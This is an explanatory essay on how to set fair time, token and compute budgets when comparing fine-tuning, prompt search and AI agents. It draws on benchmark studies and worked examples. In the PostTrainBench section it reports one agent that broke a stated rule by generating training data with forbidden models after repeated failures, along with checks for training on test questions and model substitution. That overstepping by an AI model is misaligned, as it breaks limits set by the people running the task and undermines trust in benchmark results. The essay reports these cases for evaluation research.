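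The conversion also assumes that new hardware changes every method's speed by the same factor. But Dahl and colleagues found that on several workloads, the training algorithm Adafactor took 10% to 20% longer per step than AdamW, a standard algorithm, on the benchmark's GPUs, while the two were much closer on TPUs. Converting a limit with AdamW's ratio would therefore make it easier for Adafactor to meet on one machine than on the other. It is safest to rerun the reference and every method compared with it on the same machine, and to use the ratio only when those reruns would take too much compute.

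### A 30-minute example

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare fine-tuning with a prompt search on a model with 8 billion parameters, and uses fine-tuning as the reference. The figures below are round numbers for illustration, not measurements. They assume that:

- training updates every weight, on 120 million tokens in total
- each of eight GPUs sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second during training
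- the same eight GPUs together generate 20,000 tokens per second during the search
- each rollout consists of 2,000 generated tokens, and reading the prompt, scoring the answer and proposing new prompts take no time

At 6*N* FLOPs per token, the reference run needs

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.2 × 10⁸) = 5.76 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs.

The eight GPUs together perform 3.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second, so the run lasts 1,800 seconds. The cap is 30 minutes, or 4 GPU-hours.

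At 20,000 tokens per second, the search generates 36 million tokens in 30 minutes, enough for 18,000 rollouts. If the evaluator had matched FLOPs instead, the search would get ten times as many. Each rollout takes 3.2 × 10¹³ FLOPs, at 2*N* FLOPs per generated token, so a budget of 5.76 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs would allow 180,000 rollouts. The difference arises because the GPUs do arithmetic ten times faster in training than in generation, where they spend much of their time moving weights through memory. Generating the 180,000 rollouts would take five hours.

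The search may also have to wait for scores. Suppose it sends each round of answers to an outside judge and needs 60 seconds to get the scores back before it can propose new prompts. The wait alone would limit it to 30 rounds in 30 minutes. With 100 rollouts per round, generation adds 10 seconds, so the search would complete 25 rounds, or 2,500 rollouts. The GPUs would be busy for about four of the 30 minutes.

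The budget also depends on decisions about the reference run. If the evaluator trains a low-rank adapter, at about 4*N* FLOPs per token and the same number of FLOPs per second, the run finishes in 20 minutes and the search gets a third fewer rollouts. If the evaluator needed five full training runs to find a good learning rate and counts them all, the cap rises to two and a half hours.

| How the evaluator sets the cap | Time for the search | Rollouts |
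|---|---|---|
| Same time as one full fine-tuning run | 30 minutes | 18,000 |
| The same, with a 60-second wait after every 100 rollouts | 30 minutes | 2,500 |
| Same time as one adapter run | 20 minutes | 12,000 |
| Same time as five full fine-tuning runs | 2.5 hours | 90,000 |
| Same FLOPs as one full fine-tuning run | 5 hours | 180,000 |

An evaluator could argue that any of these caps gives both methods the same budget, but the largest allows 72 times as many rollouts as the smallest.

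The evaluator could also have used the search as the reference. If the search normally stops after 3,000 rollouts and never has to wait, it takes five minutes. In that time, fine-tuning would process only 20 million of its 120 million tokens. Running the comparison once with each method as the reference would show whether the winner depends on this choice.

### Limits fixed in advance

Evaluators can avoid choosing a reference by fixing the limit beforehand, as Pimpale and colleagues did when they capped messages and tokens. No single method determines such a limit, and other researchers can reuse it without repeating a reference run. However, the limit may be far from what any of the methods needs.

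Agrawal and colleagues derived one budget from a reference run and fixed another. They based GEPA's cap on MIPROv2, but ran GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, for 500 training steps of 48 rollouts each, or 24,000 rollouts on every benchmark. That is between 3.4 and 13 times GEPA's total, so only the comparison with MIPROv2 is matched. The totals also cover different things, since most of GEPA's rollouts were for validation, while GRPO's 24,000 were all for training. GRPO also ran validation every 20 steps, which would add 7,500 rollouts on HoVer if each check used all 300 of that benchmark's validation tasks.

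AlgoPerf's organisers fixed a rough total of 100 hours in advance, then used a reference run to convert each workload's share into seconds. They tripled every limit for algorithms that must tune themselves during the timed run. That multiplier is a judgement about how much extra time self-tuning deserves, which a reference run could not have supplied.

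## What elapsed time measures and what it leaves out

A time limit is the easiest budget to enforce, because every machine has a clock. But any delay in a run counts against the method, even if the method didn't cause it.

### The case for wall-clock time

Dahl and colleagues chose wall-clock time for AlgoPerf because they wanted measurements that matter in practice and did not want to restrict how a training algorithm could work. People who train a network care how long it will take, and they can't learn that from the number of training steps because the designer of an algorithm decides what a step is. One algorithm may process 256 examples per step and another 4,096. Counting gradients, the calculations that show how each weight should change, has a similar problem because algorithms differ in which derivatives they compute, and some select their own training examples.

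Elapsed time also reflects how well a method uses the hardware. Data echoing, for example, reuses loaded examples when the processor would otherwise be idle, waiting for new ones. An algorithm that needs little memory can process larger batches and so keep more of a GPU busy, while one that needs a lot of memory may be impractical even if it takes few steps. Likewise, in elicitation, a prompt search that tests 100 candidates at once finishes sooner than one that tests them in turn, which helps anyone working to a deadline.

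The argument depends on every method running on the same system. Dahl and colleagues take this to mean the same processors, memory and connections between them, and the same software versions. The condition applies only to the final timed runs. Entrants can tune their algorithms on any other machine, provided they use it consistently, because tuning only compares settings of one algorithm. Some earlier competitions let entrants use any hardware, and Dahl and colleagues object that this makes it impossible to tell whether a better result came from the algorithm or from a more powerful machine.

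The organisers also have to decide when the clock runs. AlgoPerf stops it at intervals to test the network, and its rules forbid entrants from scheduling computation during those pauses. An evaluator who leaves scoring out of the time limit needs a similar rule, or a prompt search could keep generating prompts while the clock is stopped.

### Parallel and sequential work

Adding GPUs does not speed up every method equally. Suppose method A takes 100 minutes on one GPU and method B takes 150. If 80% of A's work divides evenly among eight GPUs and the rest has to run in sequence, A takes 20 + 80/8 = 30 minutes. If 99% of B's work divides this way, B takes 1.5 + 148.5/8, or about 20 minutes. Only B would finish within a 25-minute limit, although A is faster on one GPU. In practice both would take somewhat longer, because the GPUs have to exchange data.

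FLOP counts do not reflect that parallel operations run much faster than sequential ones on modern hardware, so Li, Wallace and colleagues (2020) reported time in *Train Large, Then Compress*. They found that larger language models usually improved faster, both per training step and per second. In translation, though, their largest model improved faster per step than the next largest but more slowly per second. They attributed this to the overhead of running it on their limited hardware, so a more powerful machine might have reversed the ranking by time.

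Fine-tuning methods can also differ in how much of their work is sequential. *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (Yerram, He and Choi, 2026) examines ways of training a model to reason in a short series of internal vectors instead of written steps. In one group of methods, the model generates these vectors during training, and each depends on the one before, so a training step needs several forward passes in sequence. CODI, a method in this group, used six vectors. Yerram and colleagues propose C-MTP, which builds the vectors directly from a written solution by averaging the representations of neighbouring tokens. Because the whole solution is available in advance, the trainer can process the example in a single forward pass.

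The extra passes may add little arithmetic, since a trainer that keeps earlier results in memory processes only one new vector per pass. They still add elapsed time, because each pass can't start until the previous one finishes.

A method whose training step takes half as long as another's can process twice as many examples in the same time. A time limit preserves this advantage, while a limit on the number of examples removes it. The time limit is more informative when examples are plentiful, as they were for Yerram and colleagues, who had about 385,000 arithmetic problems. When examples are scarce, the faster method soon has to repeat them, and the extra steps help less.

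A faster method is also useful only if it learns about as well as the slower one. With a small Llama model, C-MTP scored 62.1% on one set of word problems and CODI scored 60.3%. On another set, C-MTP scored 95.3% and CODI scored 99.1%. But when Yerram and colleagues trained on longer, more realistic solutions, both approaches reached only about 35% of the accuracy of a model trained to write out its reasoning. Training on more examples within the time limit seems unlikely to close a gap that large.

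### Software, memory and background load

Elapsed time depends on how a method is implemented, so a method can look slow because its code is badly written. AlgoPerf's rules limit this problem by forbidding entrants to speed up the low-level operations that every algorithm uses, though entrants can still write their own part of the program efficiently.

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an algorithm's implementation can affect its speed. The paper compares 13 entries on an updated AlgoPerf with nine workloads and four A100 GPUs. Each entry had to use the same settings for every workload. Two entries were versions of Muon, which does a compute-heavy calculation on each weight matrix before updating it. One was written in the software framework JAX and the other in PyTorch. The JAX version repeated the whole calculation on every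 GPU. The PyTorch version divided the matrices among the GPUs, sent results between them while other work continued, and used less precise numbers. On a scale where 1 means the fastest on every workload, the JAX version scored 0.28 and the PyTorch version 0.42.

The better program accounts for only part of this gap, because the two versions also used different hyperparameters, the settings that a person chooses before training. Kasimbeg and colleagues changed one thing at a time:

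| Framework | Calculation | Hyperparameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAX | Repeated on every GPU | JAX version's | 0.285 |
| PyTorch | Repeated on every GPU | JAX version's | 0.297 |
| PyTorch | Divided among GPUs | JAX version's | 0.314 |
| PyTorch | Divided among GPUs | PyTorch version's | 0.423 |
| PyTorch | Repeated on every GPU | PyTorch version's | 0.383 |

Changing the hyperparameters closed almost four-fifths of the gap. Dividing the calculation added 0.017 with the JAX version's hyperparameters and 0.040 with the PyTorch version's, so a faster program helped more when the hyperparameters were good. The benefit was large for translation and for predicting clicks on advertisements, where big matrices hold most of the weights, and negligible for language modelling, where the ordinary forward and backward passes take most of the time.

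Kasimbeg and colleagues then rescored every entry by the number of steps it took to reach the target, instead of the time. The JAX version of Muon and DiLoCo, an algorithm that runs one optimiser inside another, both did slightly better by steps than by time, because each step makes relatively good progress but is slow to run.

This rescoring probably understates the difference between the two measures, because a run that missed the time limit still counted as a failure even if it was making good progress per step. Kasimbeg and colleagues acknowledge this and say they would ideally have continued the runs up to a step limit. Entrants also chose their own batch sizes, so a low step count may only mean that each step processed more examples.

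The PyTorch version of Schedule-Free AdamW, which needs no preset learning-rate schedule, ranked first by elapsed time. The JAX version reached the target on a different set of workloads, which Kasimbeg and colleagues attribute to differences in speed between the frameworks.

Differences in software speed are harder to control when an evaluator compares fine-tuning with prompting. Two training algorithms can share most of their software, but fine-tuning runs on a training program and prompt search runs on a text-generation program. If the text-generation program is slow, the prompt search completes fewer rollouts in the same time, and a lower score for that reason isn't evidence against prompting as a method. Evaluators can at least report how many tokens per second each program processed, so that readers can see whether one was unusually slow.

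Memory limits both methods, though not equally. If a model nearly fills a GPU, training has to use smaller batches, and the text-generation program can work on fewer answers at once. Moving to a GPU with more memory may therefore help one method more than the other, even if it does arithmetic no faster.

Network traffic and other jobs also use up a method's time, but Dahl and colleagues expect both to matter little on a single server that runs no other demanding program. Researchers who share a computing cluster often lack that control. Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) say in *No Train No Gain* that timings can vary even on identical hardware, because of differences in the processor's clock rate or operations that do not run identically each time.

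### Remote model services

These problems are worse when the model runs on another company's computers. The evaluator doesn't know how many processors handled the requests or how many other customers were using the service. The company also limits how many requests or tokens each customer can use per minute.

Suppose a prompt search has 30 minutes, and each rollout takes 40 seconds and 5,000 tokens. If the search sends one request at a time, it completes 45 rollouts. With 100 requests running at once, it completes 4,500. With 500, it could complete 22,500, but a limit of 2 million tokens per minute would hold it to 12,000. The method, model and time limit are the same in every case, but the number of rollouts depends on the evaluator's software and the terms of the account.

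Suppose the evaluator compares this search with fine-tuning on eight local GPUs for the same 30 minutes. The fine-tuning run uses 4 GPU-hours, but nobody outside the service knows how many the search uses. The evaluator can expand the search in almost the same time by sending more requests at once, although 12,000 rollouts cost about 267 times as much as 45. To speed up the training run, they would need more GPUs. Matching elapsed time therefore provides very little evidence about which method uses resources better.

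It only shows which method gives better results in half an hour for someone with those eight GPUs and that account. Even that result may change if the service becomes busier or changes its limits. If the model's weights are available, the evaluator can avoid the problem by running both methods on the same local GPUs. Otherwise, it is best to fix the number of simultaneous requests in advance and report tokens and money alongside the time.

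### Reference system time

Kaddour and colleagues propose a measure that keeps the practical meaning of time but removes much of the variation between machines. Reference system time is the number of iterations a run completes, on any machine, multiplied by the average time per iteration on a chosen reference machine:

reference system time = iterations completed × seconds per iteration on the reference machine

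Reference system time is the number of iterations in a run multiplied by the average time per iteration on a reference machine, measured over 1,000 iterations. If an iteration takes 0.25 seconds on that machine, a run of 100,000 iterations has a reference system time of 25,000 seconds, or about 6.9 hours. This figure is the same whether the run actually took five hours on a faster machine or twelve on a busy one.

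This measure lets researchers give methods comparable budgets even when they run on different machines. A slow disk or a competing job no longer reduces the number of iterations a method gets. Unlike with a count of iterations, a longer iteration also uses more of the budget. Kaddour and colleagues used the measure to set budgets of 6, 12 and 24 hours for training the language models BERT and T5.

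Li and colleagues had already done something similar. They trained their models on a mix of TPUs and V100 GPUs, but calculated training times from each model's speed on a single V100, averaged over 100 steps once the speed had settled.

The result still depends on the reference machine. Kaddour and colleagues used an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, as the reference for BERT and an A100 for T5, so an hour represents different amounts of computing in the two experiments. Li and colleagues point out that very large batches take relatively less time on several GPUs than on the single GPU they used for timing, so their figures may slightly understate the benefit of such batches. An inefficient program is also still inefficient on the reference machine, which adds to the method's measured time.

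Reference system time works best when every iteration takes about the same time, or when iteration time changes predictably. Layer stacking, one technique that Kaddour and colleagues tested, starts with a small model and doubles its number of layers during training. Iterations take longer after each doubling, but an evaluator can time each model size separately and add up the results.

Elapsed time suits prompt search poorly because rollouts vary so much. One may end after a short answer and another after a long series of tool calls, and prompts often grow as the search adds instructions and examples. Suppose rollouts average 1,000 tokens at the start of a search and grow steadily to 4,000 by the end. The average is then 2,500, so an evaluator who estimates the total time from only the first few rollouts will underestimate it by a factor of about 2.5, if time is proportional to length.

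Estimating time from the number of tokens instead of the number of rollouts would help. The evaluator could measure how long the reference machine takes to read a token and to write one, then multiply each time by the number of tokens read or written. Dahl and colleagues make a similar suggestion for training algorithms, that an agreed value for each basic operation might be enough to replace standard hardware. For prompt search, the evaluator would also have to add any time spent waiting for tools and fix the number of rollouts that run at once, because generating 100 answers together takes far less time than generating them one after another.

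### AgentGrad under equal time and equal tokens

An appendix to *AgentGrad* (Chu, Seo and colleagues, 2026) compares a set of results under a time budget and a token budget. *AgentGrad* introduces a prompt optimiser for systems made up of several model calls, each with its own prompt. When the system fails a training task, the optimiser gives a hint to one call at a time to find which prompt needs to change. It then groups similar corrections and rewrites the prompt.

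Chu and colleagues compared AgentGrad with MIPROv2, GEPA and TextGrad, another optimiser that rewrites prompts in response to written criticism. They used GPT-5-mini, a commercial model accessed through a remote service. On each benchmark in the main experiment, every optimiser had the same number of rollouts, which came to 23,973 per optimiser across all five benchmarks. Their use of other resources varied widely. The table gives averages per benchmark, with the last column calculated from the totals.

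| Optimiser | Minutes | Tokens (millions) | Cost | Tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPROv2 | 608 | 57.2 | $54.54 | 94,000 |
| TextGrad | 647 | 66.1 | $96.82 | 102,000 |
| GEPA | 337 | 31.6 | $34.73 | 94,000 |
| AgentGrad | 136 | 23.1 | $27.14 | 169,000 |

AgentGrad used fewer tokens than the others and processed them faster. Chu and colleagues explain that 72% of its new prompts pass a small first test, against 28% for GEPA, so a larger share go on to a test on the full validation set. These larger tests and the reuse of stored results let it complete more rollouts per minute. The speed advantage would probably shrink on an account that allowed fewer simultaneous requests.

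In the appendix, Chu and colleagues compared the optimisers twice, first giving each one the time that AgentGrad had used on each benchmark, and then the number of tokens it had used. AgentGrad had used the least time and the fewest tokens on every benchmark, so it could finish its normal run while the others had to stop early. Each cell in the table below gives the score for equal time, then the score for equal tokens. The last column is the average gain over the original prompts, in points.

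| Optimiser | HotpotQA | HoVer | PUPA | IFBench | MATH | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3 | 58.1 | 84.7 | 73.1 | 76.5 | – |
| MIPROv2 | 50.1 / 56.3 | 54.3 / 61.9 | 86.5 / 88.1 | 75.1 / 74.6 | 75.3 / 79.9 | 0.51 / 4.41 |
| TextGrad | 64.8 / 65.8 | 52.7 / 52.7 | 89.2 / 89.6 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 77.1 / 77.1 | 3.33 / 3.61 |
| GEPA | 66.3 / 68.3 | 62.6 / 63.1 | 88.7 / 89.1 | 74.9 / 75.2 | 78.7 / 85.5 | 6.47 / 8.51 |
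| AgentGrad | 73.9 / 73.9 | 64.8 / 64.8 | 95.2 / 95.2 | 76.1 / 76.1 | 87.6 / 87.6 | 11.76 / 11.76 |

(IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and MATH consists of competition problems.)

AgentGrad came first on every benchmark under both budgets, but its lead over GEPA fell from 5.29 points under equal time to 3.26 under equal tokens. The time limit cut its rivals' budgets much more than the token limit did. Across the five benchmarks, GEPA had 40% of the time it had used in the main experiment under the time limit, and 73% of the tokens under the token limit. The corresponding figures for MIPROv2 were 22% and 40%.

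About two-thirds of GEPA's improvement under the token limit came from MATH, where its score rose from 78.7 to 85.5. GEPA processed about 62,000 tokens per minute on that benchmark, compared with AgentGrad's 152,000, so a limit of 88 minutes stopped it long before it had used as many tokens as AgentGrad.

With equal rollouts, as in the main experiment, the average gains were 5.66 points for MIPROv2, 6.33 for TextGrad, 9.24 for GEPA and 11.76 for AgentGrad. This is in one way the strongest evidence for AgentGrad, because the other methods used more time and tokens and still scored lower. But the lead is uneven, since AgentGrad beat GEPA by less than two points on HoVer and IFBench, and the HoVer difference is within the margin of error.

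On PUPA, MIPROv2 took twice as long as AgentGrad and used 55% more tokens, but it cost slightly less ($19.81 against $20.53) because more of its tokens were input tokens, which are cheaper. An evaluator who matched the two methods by dollar cost would therefore have let MIPROv2 finish its full run.

TextGrad and MIPROv2 also swapped the lower places, with TextGrad ahead under equal time and MIPROv2 ahead under equal tokens. The evidence that the choice of unit caused this swap is weak. On MATH, the two limits gave MIPROv2 almost the same share of its full run, 20% of its time or 20% of its tokens, yet its average score was 4.6 points higher under the token limit, with a standard error of 3.6 points. One lucky run could produce a difference like that. If MIPROv2 had scored the same on MATH under both limits, its average gain under equal tokens would have been about 3.5 points, just below TextGrad's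 3.61, and TextGrad would have stayed ahead.

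## What happens at the deadline: unfinished training, plateaus and unused time

A deadline affects methods differently because only some can stop at any moment. A prompt search usually keeps the best prompt it has found so far, so it has something to submit whenever time runs out. A fine-tuning run follows a schedule with a fixed end, and the model it has halfway through is usually worse than one trained on a shorter schedule. AI agents that organise their own work can instead stop with most of their time unused.

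### Why half a training run is not a short training run

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Trainers usually start with a high rate and lower it over the planned length of the run. One common plan, the cosine schedule, sets the rate at time *t* in a run of length *T* to

η(*t*) = ½ η_max (1 + cos(π*t*/*T*))

where η_max is the peak rate. The rate falls slowly at first, reaches half its peak at the midpoint and ends at zero. (Many runs also begin with a short warm-up, in which the rate rises to its peak.)

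Kaddour and colleagues point out that models tend to perform best only once the learning rate has fully decayed. While the rate is high, the weights keep overshooting a good solution. The smaller steps at the end let them settle.

In the earlier 30-minute example, an evaluator who used the prompt search to set the budget would allow fine-tuning only five minutes. If they stopped the 30-minute run at that point, the learning rate would still be at 93% of its peak. A run planned for five minutes would train on the same 20 million tokens and also complete its learning-rate schedule, so only that run shows what fine-tuning can do in five minutes. If the unfinished run beats the prompt search anyway, the evaluator can still conclude that fine-tuning wins at this budget, because a finished run would probably have won by more.

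Some training algorithms, such as Schedule-Free AdamW, avoid this problem because they don't need the training length set in advance. Some prompt searches, however, do depend on a planned length. MIPROv2, for example, prepares its candidate instructions and examples before it searches among combinations of them, so an early deadline can leave little time for the search.

### Schedules and budgets in the same unit

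A comparison can contain an unfinished run even if every method completed its training. Suppose researchers train a baseline and a new method for 100,000 iterations each, and the two end with similar scores. The baseline takes ten hours and the new method takes eight. The researchers conclude that their method is faster because the baseline was still behind at eight hours. But the baseline had then done only 80,000 iterations, and on a cosine schedule its learning rate was still about 10% of the peak. With a schedule of 80,000 iterations, it might have reached the same score in eight hours.

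The researchers in this example set the budget in iterations but compared scores at a point in time. Kaddour and colleagues found this fault in the papers that introduced four of the methods they tested. Their rule is to train every method to a fixed budget, measure performance at the end, and lower the learning rate on a schedule measured in the same unit as the budget. The same applies to any other setting that changes during training.

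To follow the rule under a time limit, the training program sets *t*/*T* at each step to the fraction of the time that has passed. Under a token limit, it uses the fraction of tokens processed. If the limit is in minutes but the schedule is in steps, a slow disk can leave the run unfinished, while an unexpectedly fast machine will complete the schedule early and leave time unused. Kaddour and colleagues measured both the budget and the schedule in reference system time, their estimate of how long a run would take on a standard machine.

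### A ranking that reverses between six and 24 hours

Kaddour and colleagues applied this rule to six methods meant to make training more efficient. They trained small language models from scratch, each on a single GPU, with budgets of 6, 12 and 24 hours, and repeated the runs with three random seeds. The methods are now a few years old and the models were small even by 2023 standards, but the results still show clearly how a ranking can depend on the budget.

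They compared four of the methods with ordinary AdamW training on T5, a model that turns one text into another. Layer stacking starts with a shallow model and deepens it, while layer dropping skips randomly chosen layers during training. Lion and Sophia replace AdamW as the optimizer. After the timed training, they fine-tuned every model in the same way on a large collection of written tasks. The table shows how closely the models' answers matched the reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 100, with the standard deviation across seeds.

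| Method | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 34.2 ± 0.2 | 38.3 ± 0.4 | 39.5 ± 0.1 |
| Layer stacking | 38.9 ± 0.2 | 39.2 ± 0.1 | 38.9 ± 0.2 |
| Layer dropping | 31.5 ± 0.3 | 34.4 ± 0.8 | 38.0 ± 0.5 |
| Lion | 20.8 ± 1.1 | 30.7 ± 0.4 | 33.7 ± 0.0 |
| Sophia | 26.7 ± 0.8 | 31.5 ± 0.8 | 34.1 ± 1.1 |

Layer stacking led the baseline by 4.7 points at six hours and by 0.9 at 12, then trailed it by 0.6 at 24. It had plateaued by six hours, while the baseline was still improving at 24. A researcher who tested only the six-hour budget would have recommended layer stacking with some confidence. The gap at 24 hours is small but several times the spread between seeds.

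With BERT, a model for classifying text, layer stacking was 0.3 points behind the plain baseline on one set of language tasks at six hours and 1.1 points ahead at 24. Scores varied by about a point between seeds in some conditions, so neither gap is reliable, and Kaddour and colleagues conclude that no method improved on the baseline at 24 hours. Still, the gap moved in the opposite direction from T5's, so an evaluator can't predict from one model which way a gap will move on another.

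The results also depended on the choice of score. At 24 hours, layer stacking had the lowest training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) on both models, but on T5 it scored below the baseline on the written tasks.

Kaddour and colleagues also checked whether the time limit had been unfair to the two of the six methods that use extra computation to choose which training examples to learn from. They repeated a 12-hour BERT experiment without counting that computation, so both methods ran as many iterations as the baseline. With it counted, one would have needed about 1.7 times as long as the baseline and the other about 5.3 times. In the repeated experiment, the methods scored 77.9 and 77.2, compared with 77.8 for the baseline, so matching iterations instead of time would not have changed the conclusion about either.

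### Retuning the baselines for every budget

Those experiments concern training from scratch. *Adaptation Circuits for Compute-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Kialy and Ben-Artzi, 2026) reports a test closer to elicitation, because it starts from a trained model. The model classifies images, and each task has 1,000 training images. The paper's method, circuit fine-tuning (CFT), uses 32 of those images to estimate which parts of the network matter most for the task, then trains only those parts, about 15% of the weights. The paper compares CFT with full fine-tuning and with five methods that train between 0.1% and 1.2% of the weights.

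They first used the baselines' published recipes, which are meant for 100 passes through the data (epochs), and measured accuracy at earlier points. CFT ran on a 35-epoch schedule. After ten epochs CFT was well ahead, but it had completed 29% of its schedule and the baselines only 10% of theirs. The published recipe for SSF, one of the five baselines, uses the first ten epochs for warm-up.

Kialy and Ben-Artzi recognised that the long schedules might explain part of this early lead, so they ran a second comparison. They trained every method separately for budgets of 10, 20, 30 and 35 epochs, with a schedule that ended at the deadline. For each baseline, they also shortened the warm-up in proportion and tried five learning rates on each task and budget.

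| Method | Epoch 10 of a longer run (19 tasks) | Run planned for 10 epochs (6 tasks) | Run planned for 35 epochs (6 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFT | 70.2% | 74.7% | 77.8% |
| Full fine-tuning | 55.8% | 74.0% | 75.5% |
| SPT | 60.1% | 73.1% | 77.1% |
| SSF | 65.2% | 72.5% | 76.6% |
| LoRA | 63.1% | 71.1% | 73.9% |
| GPS | 66.2% | 69.7% | 75.0% |
| Pro-VPT | 53.4% | 66.8% | 73.6% |

CFT's lead over full fine-tuning at ten epochs fell from 14.4 points to 0.7. Full fine-tuning rose from fifth of the six baselines to first, and GPS fell from first to fifth. The two comparisons used different sets of tasks, so the change of schedule and learning rate can't explain all of these shifts. But shifts this large suggest that the first comparison mostly measured how much of its training recipe each method had completed.

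The best baseline also depended on the budget. It was full fine-tuning at 10 epochs, SSF at 20, and SPT at 30 and 35. Full fine-tuning hardly improved after 20 epochs, and LoRA got slightly worse. CFT beat the best baseline by 0.7 to 1.0 points at every budget. That lead is modest, since CFT's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.5 points across different ways of selecting the parts to train.

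However, the methods took different amounts of time to train for the same number of epochs. Compared with an epoch of full fine-tuning, an epoch took 0.74 times as long with LoRA, the fastest method, and 1.69 times as long with Pro-VPT, the slowest. Ten epochs took about 34 seconds with CFT, including the selection step, and about 37 with full fine-tuning, so a time limit would not have changed that comparison much. In the 63 seconds that Pro-VPT needed for ten epochs, LoRA could have done about 23, although the extra epochs would have helped little on these tasks.

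### Ten hours allowed, and how many used

In the studies above, the researchers decided how long each run would last. An agent that decides for itself may use much less time than it is allowed. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents ten hours on one H100 GPU to train a small language model for a particular test. The agents could search the web, choose their own data and write their own training programs. The researchers ran the leading agents three times on each of the 28 combinations of four models and seven tests.

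In the first version of *PostTrainBench*, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the versions that their developers had trained to follow instructions. The conference version gives 27.9% for the best agent. Newer agents do much better. *RSI-Prime* (2026), which uses version 1.2 of the benchmark, reports 53.7% for Claude Fable 5.1. That score covers only one of the four models and uses revised weights, so it isn't comparable with the earlier averages.

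Rank and colleagues also tested the untrained models with a few worked examples in the prompt, which raised their average score from 7.5% to 18.1%. The models that Claude Opus 4.6 had spent up to ten hours training averaged 5.1 points higher than the prompted models, but this lead came entirely from one test, which requires the model to write a correctly formatted call to a piece of software. On the other six tests together, the prompted models did slightly better.

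Rank and colleagues varied the time limit for two agents. With one hour, the agents reached about 10% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving at around five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving at ten. When the researchers raised the limit to 20 hours, agents often stopped well before ten hours, and they dropped the experiment.

Many agents also used little of the standard ten hours. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically finished within two or three. GPT-5.3 Codex averaged 53 minutes at its medium reasoning setting and scored 13.8%, and averaged 99 minutes at its high setting and scored 17.8%. At both settings it left more than 80% of its time unused, so its scores reflect one or two hours of work rather than ten.

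Among agents running in the same scaffold, those that worked longer tended to score higher. Rank and colleagues suggest that agents might do better if encouraged to use all of their time. That is plausible, but stronger models may simply work for longer, in which case the correlation would be weak evidence of what extra time does for a given model. GPT-5.1 Codex Max did not score higher when it worked longer. It scored 19.7% in about four hours at medium reasoning and 17.2% in about five and a half hours at high reasoning. The paper gives the spread of the medium score as 2.5 points in one place and 8.3 in another, and with either figure the difference could be chance.

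A better test is to make the same agent continue. In April 2026, the public PostTrainBench leaderboard added entries for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in which a person told the agent to continue each time it stopped before the deadline. The leaderboard lists these separately from the ordinary entries, which is sensible because an ordinary entry measures what the agent does when left alone, while a reprompted one is closer to measuring what it can do.

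Agents sometimes make the opposite mistake and start training that can't finish before the deadline. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 started a training job on about 203,000 examples. The job hit a time limit after five hours and 43 minutes, when it was 38% complete and needed another nine hours. With less than four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and got a model that solved 28.7% of the programming problems. A last training job on 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3%. The ten-hour score therefore mostly reflects work from the final four hours.

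Longer runs also give an agent more opportunity to break the rules. Early in one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's models. About seven hours in, after repeated failures, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the model's context window. They used another model to check for training on test questions and for substituted models, and gave any flagged run the untrained model's score.

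### Making agents use the budget

In June 2026, researchers directly examined unused budgets with a task in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to learn a hidden judge's tastes. The agent wrote prompts for a smaller model that composed poems, and the judge, also a language model, scored the poems. Each score counted as one label, and the budget was set in labels. With a larger budget, the agent used more labels but a smaller share of those available.

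Two changes together roughly doubled the final score at every label budget. The first was a note in the prompt that near-perfect scores were possible, with some general advice on how to keep experimenting. The second was a handoff whenever the agent submitted its answer, in which a fresh copy took over with a summary and all the files from the earlier work.

The note alone made the agent more efficient, raising scores without using any more labels. With a budget of 10,000 labels, handoffs also made it work for longer. Forcing the agent to spend its budget was much less useful. When the researchers told it that the final test would open only after it had used 95% of its labels, it spent many of them rescoring old prompts in large batches. When they kept telling it to work harder, it claimed in 13 of 15 runs that it had run out of useful ideas, with more than half of its labels left on average.

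Handoffs helped even when a single agent used nearly all of its labels. With a budget of 1,000 labels, replacing the agent after every 200 still raised the score, but it took about 2.4 times as many tokens for the same number of labels. A comparison matched only on labels would miss this difference in token use.

These results come from one artificial task with five hidden judges, so the doubling may not carry over to other work. They do show that an agent can stop long before it has run out of ways to improve. Evaluators who find a plateau should therefore check whether the agents were still working without improving or had stopped.

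### Scores at several budgets

A single deadline can hide a crossing, a plateau or an early stop, so it is better to report each method's score at several budgets. In Kaddour and colleagues' T5 results, the scores for layer stacking and the baseline cross somewhere between 12 and 24 hours. A straight line between the two measured gaps puts the crossing at about 19 hours, but this is a rough estimate, and an evaluator who needed a more precise time would have to add a run at 18 hours.

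Fine-tuning needs a separate run, with its own complete schedule, for each budget tested. If each budget is double the one before, all the runs together take less than twice as long as the longest one. Runs of 6, 12 and 24 hours take 42 hours in total, and the total stays below 48 even with added runs of three hours, 90 minutes and so on. Retuning the learning rate for each budget takes additional time. A prompt search that can stop at any time needs only one long run, provided the evaluator saves the best prompt at each deadline, chooses it without looking at the test tasks, and tests all the saved prompts afterwards.

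For agents, the evaluator should also report how much of each budget the runs used. If an agent is allowed ten hours but stops after two, its score belongs at ten hours on a plot of time allowed and at two hours on a plot of time used. Readers can use the first plot to see what to expect from setting a longer limit, and the second to see how much work produced the score.

The points are comparable only if every entrant had the limit stated on the plot. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (September 2025) reported that the developers of OB-1, an agent on its leaderboard, had resubmitted their scores with the correct time limits at the organisers' request. OB-1 came first again, but new runs were needed to establish that the wrong limits had not decided the top place.

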